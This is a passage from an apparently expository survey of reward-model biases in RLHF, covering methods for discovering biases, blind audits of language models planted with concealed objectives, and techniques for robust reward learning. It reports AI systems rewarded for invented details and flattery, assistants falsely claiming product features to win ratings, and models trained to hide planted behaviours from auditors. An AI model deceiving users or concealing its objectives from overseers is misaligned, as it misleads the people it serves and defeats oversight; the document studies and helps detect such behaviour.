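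Christian and colleagues suggest that the reward models learned to penalise mentions of identity groups because these groups appear mostly in harmful examples that annotators rejected. If so, the models turned people's objection to abuse into a penalty for mentioning its victims. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the training data, and the bias may come partly from the underlying language models, which *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* investigated with the same exhaustive search.

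This search requires only the reward model's scores, but one-word answers can't show whether the model rewards flattery or false confidence, and there are too many possible paragraphs to score them all. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) instead uses a language model to suggest traits that high-scoring responses may share. Other language models write pairs of responses that differ, as nearly as possible, only in one of these traits. A trait counts as a bias if it raises the reward on average but a separate language model, acting as judge, prefers the version without it. The method keeps the most promising traits, generates variations on them and repeats the test.

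They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. One search began with the guess that typing errors raised the reward, but they lowered it. Variations on that guess led to doubled words, which lowered it even more, then to extra spaces, and finally to three spaces between every word. On questions about politics, triple spacing reliably raised the reward, an effect that people would be unlikely to test for in advance.

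A more worrying bias favored invented details in answers to questions about events that never happened. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with them only 16% of the time. The searches also confirmed that a bias can depend on the prompt. Lists raised the reward by 2.3 points in how-to guides but by only 0.02 across a broad mix of prompts.

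Because the paired responses are nearly identical, this is good evidence that the trait changes the reward, but not of why annotators chose as they did. The researchers didn't train a policy in these experiments to see whether it would start inventing details. The search can miss any bias that the judge shares, and the researchers steered it away from traits that would require rewriting most of a response.

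Explanations are worth testing because plausible ones often fail. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o explain why a reward model preferred one response to another, then tested each explanation by adding the supposed reason to the losing response and removing it from the winning one. Across three reward models, only 35–38% of the explanations moved the reward in the expected direction in both tests. Training smaller language models on the results raised the rate to 38–48%.

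A developer with access to the reward model's internals can avoid some of this guesswork. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of separate features, so anyone can calculate each feature's exact contribution. GPT-4o still has to describe what each feature represents, and its description may be wrong.

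### Following a policy through training

A reward model may have many quirks that never affect the system trained on it. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method for finding the ones that do. Obj-Disco uses checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at intervals during training. It tries to explain the reward as a simple combination of objectives written in plain language, such as "increase response length and verbosity". A language model scores each response on each objective, and the method adds objectives to the combination one at a time.

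1. It takes a random pool of prompts and picks those where the current list predicts the rewards worst, averaged over all the checkpoints.
2. It shows a language model how the responses to these prompts changed during training, along with the objectives already on the list, and asks for a description of the main trend.
3. Of the objectives proposed, it selects the one that would most reduce the error in predicting the reward.
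4. It checks that several language models, standing in for people, can apply the description consistently. It also checks that the policy's average score on the objective follows a simple curve over training, such as a straight line or one that gradually levels off. An objective that fails either check is dropped.

The method finds surprises mostly because of Step 1. A language model shown random responses tends to describe the obvious changes repeatedly, while this method directs it to the cases that those changes don't explain.

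To see whether a finished list is any good, Chen and colleagues train a new policy on the list alone and calculate

fit = average true reward of the new policy / average true reward of the original policy

"True reward" here means the reward that the original policy was trained on, not what people want. The fit was consistently above 90%, both for rewards the researchers had built from known objectives and for public reward models. This doesn't mean that the list explains 90% of the behaviour, because the ratio also depends on where the reward has its zero, which is arbitrary in a Bradley–Terry model. Average rewards of 4.5 and 5 give a fit of 90%, but subtracting 4 from every reward would turn these into 0.5 and 1 and lower the fit to 50%, without changing how either policy behaves.

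Obj-Disco gave a more useful result on a policy trained for helpfulness with a public reward model. Alongside more specific advice and longer responses, it found the objective "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", which nobody had asked for. Over 34 runs, the method found some misaligned objective 59% of the time, as judged by a language model. Showing a language model a random sample of responses never revealed one. A fixed list of 15 objectives that researchers had written in advance found one 44% of the time, so a good checklist is a strong alternative when someone already suspects the problem.

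A single run therefore misses such an objective about two times in five, though repeating the search should help. Intermediate checkpoints also help. When the researchers used only the first and last copies of the policy, one run in four found the misaligned objective, compared with three in four for the full method.

Training a new policy on the list of objectives tests causation more strongly than most methods do. When people were asked which of four responses most resembled the original policy's, they chose the Obj-Disco policy's response 36% of the time, compared with 27% for the next best and 25% expected by chance. But this tests the whole list at once, so it doesn't show that the permissiveness objective made much difference on its own. That objective had a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.35 for specific advice.

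Few outsiders could run this audit, because it requires access to the checkpoints and the reward signal. It will also tend to miss an objective that the policy already served before training, one that rises and then falls during training, or one that matters only for prompts outside the sample.

### Blind audits of a whole system

None of these experiments measures how often an auditor would find what is wrong with an unfamiliar system. Measuring that requires planting a fault and keeping it secret from the auditor, as Samuel Marks and colleagues did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Four teams investigated a language model without being told its objective, and three of them found the objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes the model as exploiting systematic biases in reward models and concealing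 that it was doing so.

That is encouraging, but it is only one model, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the model not to admit to it. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

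| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper that writes openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| A helper that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

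The three best tools used a second language model to generate many varied prompts, and made the target model produce text in formats where its training to conceal had less effect. None of them looked inside the model. Methods that read the model's internal activity sometimes helped, but not as much. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to investigate false leads.

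More information could make the audits worse. With the summaries of test conversations, the agent found deference to users in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17, but it explored less on its own and missed other behaviours it would normally have found. In another case, the summaries clearly described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent reported sycophancy.

Results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. The hardest group had learned the behaviour from examples rather than from documents describing it, and had the stronger training against confessing. For that group, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points over ordinary chat.

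These figures may not carry over to objectives that a system picks up by accident. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better. Reward models also usually haven't been trained to hide their tacit biases. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than behaviour that develops more diffusely. The auditors also knew there was something to find, whereas in a real audit nobody knows how many unwanted objectives exist or when to stop looking.

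When researchers plant a behaviour, they know which training caused it. An auditor who finds similar behaviour in a commercial system has shown only that it occurs. Tracing it to a learned reward would take further experiments, such as retraining the system with a different reward.

### Values that leave no trace

Suppose the booking assistant again learns only from pairs of flights with equal layovers, but for two travellers whose tastes differ only in that one dislikes layovers and the other doesn't mind them. Apart from chance differences, the developer ends up with the same comparisons, reward model and trained assistant for both.

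Every method described here takes one or more of these as input. Given identical inputs, it must return the same answer for both travellers, and that answer is wrong about layovers for at least one of them. Neither a better algorithm nor full access to the model's internals can change this, because the information that distinguishes the two travellers never entered the system.

An audit can still find where information is missing. It could show that the two options in each pair always had the same layover, or that the assistant will accept a 20-hour wait to save a few dollars. A language model used as a judge might well flag such a booking, because its training text includes many complaints about airports. But those complaints come from other people, and the flag would be wrong for a traveller who doesn't mind waiting. The developer has to ask travellers new questions to learn which of them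 mind.

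## Can better questions bring unstated objectives out?

Asking travellers about layovers is easy once someone suspects that layovers matter. Working out which considerations to ask about is harder, as is getting answers that reflect those considerations rather than something else the person noticed. Several research groups have therefore tried to improve the questions while the system is still collecting choices.

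### Finding what the teaching missed

The main example in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) is a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a cluttered table. Each time the person guides the arm, they keep the cup upright but pass the laptop at a different distance. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been busy watching the cup. The paper's model multiplies the weight of each feature by the attention the person gave it, much as Xing's formula does for comparisons. Zero weight and zero attention therefore produce the same demonstrations, so the robot has to ask the person to tell them apart.

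Variation in the demonstrations at least suggests what to ask about. People tend to hold a feature steady when they care about it and are attending to it, so a feature that varies widely may be one they neglected. Merker and colleagues first use a language model to remove features that probably don't matter, such as the distance to an apple on the table. Because some features naturally vary more than others, they then simulate robots that pursue each feature and robots that ignore it, and check which group the demonstrations resemble. The amount of variation can mislead if the person had no chance to vary a feature. If every possible route passed the laptop at the same distance, the demonstrations would look consistent whether or not the person cared.

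In this first version, the robot names the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations. Twelve people tried it on a real robot arm, and their new demonstrations raised the quality of the learned behaviour by about 2% of the gap between the best and worst available paths. When the robot asked for demonstrations without naming the feature, quality fell by about the same amount, even if people had first watched the robot's current behaviour. Part of the difference arose because naming the feature let the fitting procedure treat the new demonstrations as ones in which people had attended to it.

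Giving more demonstrations is hard for someone who has struggled to show everything at once. In a follow-up study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead showed people two paths and asked which they preferred. Before asking, it edited what it had learned from the demonstrations. The table illustrates this edit with made-up weights, where ± gives the standard deviation.

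| Feature | Weight learned from demonstrations | Weight after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop (well taught) | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Distance from the person (underspecified) | 0.05 ± 0.1 | Any allowed value, all equally likely |
| Distance from the apple (irrelevant) | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.1 |

From the demonstrations, the robot had inferred with fair confidence that its distance from the person hardly mattered. The edit discards that inference without replacing it. The apple had a weight only because the demonstrated paths happened to stay clear of it, so the edit shrinks that weight towards zero. A language model judges each feature's relevance ten times, and the edit shrinks the weight less when the judgements are split. With six votes out of ten for "irrelevant", the apple's weight would be 0 ± 0.13.

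The robot then looks for the pair of paths whose comparison would be most informative:

information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known

Suppose two values of the reward weight for the person are equally plausible. If one implies that people will pick path A 90% of the time and the other implies 10%, the answer provides 0.53 bits of information, out of a possible 1. If both imply 90%, or both imply 50%, it provides none. After the edit, most of the uncertainty is about the person, so the search tends to select pairs of paths that differ in how close they come to the person. Without the edit, the robot would have to use its early questions to correct its mistake.

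Finally, the robot can tell people that it is uncertain about this distance and ask them to focus on it. It then interprets their answers as if they had ignored everything else.

Merker and colleagues tested the edited beliefs on simulated teachers in two scenes, varying which features the teachers neglected. The quality of the learned behaviour was on average 13.0% higher after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten, than with a standard method that chose questions the same way but didn't edit its beliefs. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in one case where the teacher had neglected both the distance from a person and whether a sharp utensil pointed at them. These gains may be larger than real people would produce, because the simulated teachers answered according to the assumed formula.

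Asking simulated people to focus on one neglected feature helped at first, but later made the learned behaviour worse. Their answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. The method also limits the overall size of the weights, so as one grew, the others shrank.

The user study again had twelve participants, who answered ten questions in each of two coffee-carrying tasks. Editing the beliefs improved the learned reward about as much as telling people which feature to focus on, and doing both improved it most. Telling people what to focus on also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants didn't clearly prefer having these prompts. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help.

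Merker and colleagues didn't test whether the robot can discover objectives people have left unstated. They told every participant all four objectives and repeated them before each condition. They also used a simulated teacher to supply the flawed demonstrations and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features.

The method is also weakest for unusual values. The researchers told the language model to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to cause clear trouble. Someone who treasures the bowl on the table would struggle to convey this to the robot, because it starts by assuming that the bowl doesn't matter. When it asks people to focus on something else, it also interprets their answers as if they had ignored the bowl.

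### Changing how people answer

Knox and colleagues found that people compare clips by the quality of the decisions in them, whereas the standard model assumes that they add up the rewards. Researchers usually respond to such a mismatch by improving the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead tried to change how people answer so that their choices match the model.

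Participants learned a delivery game in which each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one and reaching the destination adds 50. They then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers tried to get some people to add up the points within each route, and others to judge the route's decisions by regret, as in Knox and colleagues' model.

| Change | People per group | Steering towards the sum of points | Steering towards regret |
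|---|---|---|---|
| Display each route's sum or regret | 39–43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small shift | Slight shift, possibly chance |

Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the true reward. Teaching is more practical, but learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game seems to have tired people out. Their untrained choices were also close to the regret model already, so training had less room to shift them.

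The easiest change is to reword the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards the sum, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had little effect. In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider where each route left the vehicle. The only statistically significant shift was towards regret, which the researchers hadn't intended.

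Choices that fit the model better don't always produce a better reward function. When people learned to add up points, their choices matched the sum model more closely, but rewards fitted to those choices led to good behaviour less often than rewards fitted to the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the sum model's identifiability problems. The evidence for the smaller effects is weak, since the tests compare individual choices, which came from only nine or ten people per group.

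### Asking for reasons

Asking annotators to explain their choices might reveal objectives that the choices alone don't show. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) collected written justifications along with people's choices between answers, yielding about 7,000 usable pairs. The researchers trained one language model to write a justification before naming the better answer, and another to name the better answer straight away. The model that wrote justifications scored 88.1 on RewardBench, an earlier version of the reward-model test described above, and the other scored 90.0. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the same choices scored 91.5.

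The researchers suspect that a model can infer why people prefer an answer more accurately than people can explain it, which would fit people's poor insight into their own reasons. They also warn that a larger dataset or more structured explanations might give a different result. RewardBench only measures whether a model picks the expected answer, so it doesn't measure whether an explanation helps a developer distinguish a value from a bias.

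Written reasons depend on the instructions too. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset in the series, about half of the justifications contained words related to correctness, about half contained words related to coherence, and 31% mentioned length. The guidelines limited annotators to one or two sentences. The earlier dataset had no such limit, and its justifications were more than twice as long and mentioned each of these qualities more often. So a reason may be missing because the annotator ran out of room. In the earlier project, annotators had also just rated every answer for correctness, coherence and length, which probably made them more likely to mention those qualities.

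People may have chosen partly for reasons that none of them would give. In the earlier dataset, they preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. This may be a bias towards whichever response they read last, although better models may also have written more of the second responses.

Short tags are easier for a reward model to use than free text. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of simulated robot routes, with tags giving reasons for the choices, such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". They trained a network to predict both the choice and the tags. They also tried penalizing learned rewards that were large or changed abruptly from one moment to the next, which doesn't require tags. Three annotators judged the resulting routes without knowing which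 method had produced them.

| Training | Routes judged better, low weight on human reward | Routes judged better, higher weight |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Choices and penalty | 68% | 82% |
| Choices, reasons and penalty | 67% | 80% |

Reasons helped a great deal compared with choices alone, but they did not improve these ratings once the penalty was in place. They may have helped mainly by making a network trained on few examples less erratic. This is weak evidence either way, because there were only three judges and the navigation task was simple, but it shows why a study of reasons needs a comparison with ordinary regularisation.

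### Settling the context first

OpenAI's annotators had to guess what the people who wrote the prompts wanted. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) propose establishing what the writer wants before anyone compares the answers. In one of their examples, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about vitamins and the topping's history is better for a nutrition class, but one about restaurant sales is better for a business competition. An annotator who sees only the request has to assume a purpose without stating it.

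They prove that the error in a predicted preference is at most

error given the right context + change in the prediction caused by assuming the wrong one

Suppose flight A is 3 points better than flight B for someone on a work trip. The assistant would estimate 2.5 points if told the trip's purpose, but it assumes a holiday and estimates −1. Of its 4-point error, 3.5 points come from the wrong assumption, and one question about the trip's purpose could remove them. The other 0.5 points would remain.

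Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples, paired so that changing the context reversed which answer was better. Models given no context did no better than chance. GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90% of the time when given a one-sentence criterion and 75% when given a description of the situation. A small model trained on such examples reached 98% with the criterion and 96% with the description. People checked only 100 samples and agreed with nearly all the labels.

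Adding a context to the prompt doesn't guarantee that the reward model uses it, and some models ignored it. When instructed to score bad answers higher, the smaller Llama 3 chat model still favored the answer people ordinarily prefer in 70% of Chatbot Arena pairs. These models are now old, but developers can easily run the same check on new ones.

The context can also come from earlier choices. GPT-4 Turbo invented five users and chose answers for them. The researchers' model predicted these choices 53% of the time with no information about the user, 76% with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80% with the original profile. But GPT-4 Turbo also inferred the profiles, and real people may be harder to summarise than the characters it invented.

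### Judging after the consequences

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. A shopping assistant can therefore earn a good rating by falsely claiming that a television has the resolution the customer needs. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating until the evaluator has seen what would probably happen next. A language model plays the customer, decides what to buy on the assistant's advice, and finds out whether the product is suitable before rating the assistant. The assistant can't improve its rating by making people too optimistic, because its claims don't affect the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation is sometimes wrong.

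A language model provided all the training feedback, but 200 people tested two of the finished assistants across ten shopping scenarios. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
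| Rating straight after deciding (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the item | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer relying on them would have seen no reason to prefer the assistant that gave much better advice.

The study by Liang and colleagues provides the strongest human evidence in this group of studies, though it concerns people's mistaken expectations more than their unstated values. Participants were each given a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but lacked accurate information about the products. A simulated outcome can reveal a tacit value only if it shows the thing the person values. A traveller who sees only the money saved and the arrival time doesn't learn about the night on an airport floor. Whoever decides what the simulation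 shows may leave out the same thing that the original question did.

### When a question creates its own answer

Telling people what to attend to, or teaching them a rule for choosing, may create the preference that the question was supposed to reveal. Consider another traveller, who barely minds layovers and would pay only $1 to avoid an hour of waiting. On the earlier scale, if two flights differ only in that one layover is ten hours longer, this traveller should pick the shorter layover about 52% of the time. Now suppose the assistant says "Please focus on the layover." If the traveller then considers nothing else, they might pick the shorter one 95% of the time. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to those choices would give a value of $29 for avoiding an hour, more than the $25 for the traveller who really hates waiting.

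Asking the user to make a trade-off would avoid much of this error. For example, the assistant could ask whether a flight with ten fewer hours of waiting is worth an extra $100. The participant who didn't know how much to prioritise the feature the robot had named was asking for this kind of question.

Even so, every way of asking a question influences the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option a higher rating. Survey answers also change sharply when people can say "I don't know". NVIDIA's annotators could not call two valid responses equally good, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for differences. In 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one, though a shared bias would also produce that consistency.

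According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers often give only partial reasons, or none, for decisions such as how to word the instructions. An ordinary question may therefore steer people as much as a deliberate prompt does, even though no one chose the direction. This is a fair defence of deliberate prompts, but it doesn't make every form of steering equally good.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an unstable choice can still be informative. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind, training on that as a weak preference for A is defensible. They object to treating an answer this way when the person had no preference or when the answer depended on the wording.

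A better test is whether people endorse the result later. After a few days, the assistant could tell the second traveller that it plans to spend up to $29 to save an hour of waiting. If this surprises the traveller, their reaction reveals more than another dozen comparisons would.

The robot and delivery-game studies couldn't include this test because the researchers had told participants what to want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods aim to change how people express a reward function without altering the function itself. That is plausible for points in a game, but their experiments can't show whether the same training would leave someone's own values unchanged. The study in which shoppers could return a product came closer to testing later endorsement, but the researchers had assigned those shoppers a requirement too.

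A follow-up question can also influence its answer. People will defend choices they never made, so the question should describe what the system plans to do without reminding them what they chose before.

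## Can training and optimisation be made robust to what the reward misses?

A developer who has already collected people's choices can still change how the reward model learns from them and how strongly the system optimises the learned reward. Whether this helps depends on the problem, and a remedy for one problem can be useless against another. A booking assistant that learned only from flights with equal layovers had no chance to learn how much people care about layover length. One that pays $50 extra for whichever flight comes first in a list has learned a bias. If it books a $600 flight for someone who asked for the cheapest, what it learned conflicts with the stated aim.

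### Treating the reward as evidence

A reward function usually works in the situations its designer had in mind, but it may fail in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no other kinds of ground, so she never thinks about lava, which the robot encounters after deployment.

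The robot assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward function that works well on her own maps:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces on the training maps)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward)

The last term is how plausible each reward function was beforehand. We also have to divide the first formula by its total over all the proxies Alice could have written. Otherwise, adding 100 points to everything would make a reward function look like a better explanation of her choice.

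Alice's proxy makes the robot prefer dirt to grass, which is evidence of how she values them. But the robot never touches lava on her maps, whatever value lava is given, so every possible value for lava stays as plausible as it was at the start.

A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava can still walk through it if it maximises expected reward. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, the direct route takes 6 steps and crosses lava once, and a detour takes 10 steps. The robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −20, 0 or +20. These average to zero, so the expected reward is −6 for the direct route and −10 for the detour, and the robot takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The direct route could score −26 but the detour always scores −10, so the robot takes the detour.

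They tested this on simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the ground. Their robot entered the lava much less often than one that took Alice's reward literally. The method worked even when the robot received 50 raw sensor readings for each square and had no category for lava. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because some of the lava then looked like the target.

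The same reasoning would have helped the booking assistant. Suppose every flight in its training data had a two-hour layover, and it treats −0.25, 0 and +0.25 points per hour of waiting as equally plausible. Rewards have no natural zero, so comparing worst cases requires a reference point, and the two-hour layover from the training data is a sensible one. Relative to that, the $600 flight with a two-hour layover scores −6 in all three cases. The $500 flight with a 20-hour layover scores −9.5, −5 or −0.5. The assistant avoids it because its worst case is below −6.

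The assistant would also choose a flight with a two-hour layover over a non-stop flight at the same price, because it can't rule out that the traveller likes waiting in airports. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and note that their robot would avoid a pot of gold as carefully as lava. Using common sense to exclude positive values for waiting could fix the problem, but the result would then depend heavily on whoever picks the candidates. The researchers suggest using the uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer next.

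This approach addresses unseen values but not the list bias, because the traveller's choices contain evidence about list position and the method treats a designer's errors as random rather than systematic.

### Training a bias out

If developers know that a reward model favours a trait too much, they can add training examples in which the response with that trait is the rejected one. Bharadwaj and colleagues had found that reward models favour jargon and vagueness more than people do. They took pairs in which neither response had a particular trait, used a language model to add the trait to the response people had rejected, and kept the original preference. They then fine-tuned reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

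| Trait | Change in how often the reward models disagreed with most people (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark barely changed, but disagreement rose in two cases. Before the correction, the reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did. In every pair added for this trait, the list lost, so the correction removed part of a real preference and left the models favouring lists less than people do.

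The effect on flattery is harder to judge. The reward models already favoured flattering answers less often than people did, and the correction widened the difference. The study counts this as an error because it measures agreement with people's choices. But if people would reject their own liking for flattery, the corrected models are closer to what people would endorse.

Someone also has to name a trait before a language model can add it, and few developers would think to name triple spacing. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this step in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal summary of a response into two parts and calculates the reward from only the first. A small extra network is trained to predict people's choices from the second part, and training adjusts the split to make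 those predictions fail. The two parts together must still allow the original summary to be reconstructed, so information that the reward doesn't need can go into the second part.

To test this, Yang and colleagues biased the HH-RLHF training pairs by adding a stock opening, "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test pairs, they added it to both kinds equally often. The bias lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

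It isn't obvious why this works. Training encourages the retained part to predict people's choices, and the opening predicted them very well. When only one response in a training pair had the opening, people had preferred that response 94% of the time. Yang and colleagues call the retained part causal, but the choices are the method's only evidence about causes, so the method would probably keep a preference for flattery that runs through all the data.

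Their results also show that a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs can be a poor guide to how well policies trained on it perform. On maths problems, a reward model built with an earlier method, InfoRM, ranked 66.1% of held-out pairs correctly, slightly fewer than the ordinary reward model's 67.9%. But policies trained on InfoRM's reward solved 48.0% of the problems, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary reward and 74.0% for CausalRM.

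### Keeping disagreement in the reward

Sometimes labels conflict because annotators had different instructions. In HH-RLHF, for example, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model gives the same middling score to an answer that one group likes and the other rejects as it does to an answer that everyone finds mediocre.

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that pooled choices produce a Borda count, proposed a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores. In a simple version, each response has a mean score r and a spread s, and

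P(A chosen over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. An answer that divides the two groups gets a wide spread. A cautious system can then judge responses by the low end of their distributions.

They tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, which often work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all the labels preferred the jailbroken response 25.1% of the time. Two cautious distributional models did so 20.3% and 13.4% of the time. These two models were about 66% accurate on the helpfulness labels, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

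This is a good tradeoff if harmlessness is a stated aim that helpfulness shouldn't override. But the same caution penalises any answer that a minority strongly dislikes, which could include the direct answers about abortion that PRISM's annotators preferred.

Comparisons alone also can't determine the size of the spread, because doubling every mean and every spread in the formula changes no probability. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that adding two rough quality labels is enough to determine both the mean and the spread. One label records whether a response clears a low bar, and the other whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2. If a response clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 16% of the time, its mean is 1 and its spread is about 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 1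 but the spread is about 4. Fang and colleagues got better reward models on four datasets with divided opinions, but their quality labels came from other reward models and language models, so the new reward models may have picked up those models' biases.

A normal distribution has only one peak, so it cannot represent the two peaks that a divided population may have. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows several peaks and reports that multiple peaks appear more often when human raters disagree more.

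Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, kept a single score but changed the training loss to

−log σ(reward of chosen − reward of rejected − margin)

The margin is 1 if ten simulated annotators all agree and 0 if they split evenly, so training pushes scores further apart when the annotators agree. This made the model's predictions on PRISM correlate better with people's estimates of how opinion would divide (0.658, up from 0.472). The test had only 25 examples, and a language model may wrongly predict who disagrees with whom.

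Even a system that represents disagreement perfectly has to give the user an answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods meant to respect diverse preferences can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

### Restraining the optimiser

Another approach is to assume the reward is flawed and try to stop the optimiser from exploiting it. Developers can train an ensemble of several reward models, all fitted to the same choices but from different random starting points. Where the models' scores differ, they are doubtful. To be cautious, developers can optimise for the average score minus one standard deviation, or for the lowest score.

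Bakshi and Bose tried this with five reward models in their robot experiments. With 500 simulated labels, the cautious ensemble raised the average true reward under hard search from 504 to 801, and the robot opened the drawer in all 10 runs. With 300 human labels, it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10. Reward models trained on the same labels make many of the same mistakes, and across the experiments their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

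The cautious score can leave most of the bias from the traveller's list habit in place. Suppose five reward models learn bonuses of 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 for being listed first. Their standard deviation is 0.014, so the cautious score removes about $1 of a $50 bias. The models learn similar bonuses because the traveller really does favour options listed first.

For layovers, the result depends on what training does with a weight that the data don't affect. If training pulls unused weights towards zero, all five models will give waiting almost no weight, and the ensemble won't protect against long layovers. If each model keeps its random starting weight, their scores for a 20-hour layover will differ and the assistant will avoid it. An ensemble can therefore protect against some unseen values, but only if training leaves its models with different weights for them.

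**A stronger penalty.** Developers can also change the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. RLHF normally uses KL divergence, and chi-squared divergence (χ²) is an alternative. If q is the starting probability of a response and p its new probability, then

KL = sum of p × log(p/q)

χ² = sum of (p − q)²/q

The difference matters most for rare responses. The table shows each divergence when optimisation raises the probability of one response to 50% and scales down all the others by the same factor.

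| Starting probability | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 249 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.2 | 250,000 |

Now suppose that one response in 10,000 exploits an error in the reward model and scores 10, while every other response scores 0. With a KL penalty and τ = 1, the best policy weights that response e^10 ≈ 22,000 times as heavily as the others, and ends up giving it 69% of the time. A penalty of τ × χ²/2 is almost identical for small changes, but here the best policy multiplies the response's probability by

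1 + (reward − average reward)/τ ≈ 11

and gives it 0.11% of the time. The catch is that a rare response that deserved its 10 points would be held back just as firmly.

Bakshi and Bose prove a guarantee that uses this divergence:

true gain ≥ gain in learned reward − (spread of the reward model's errors) × √χ²

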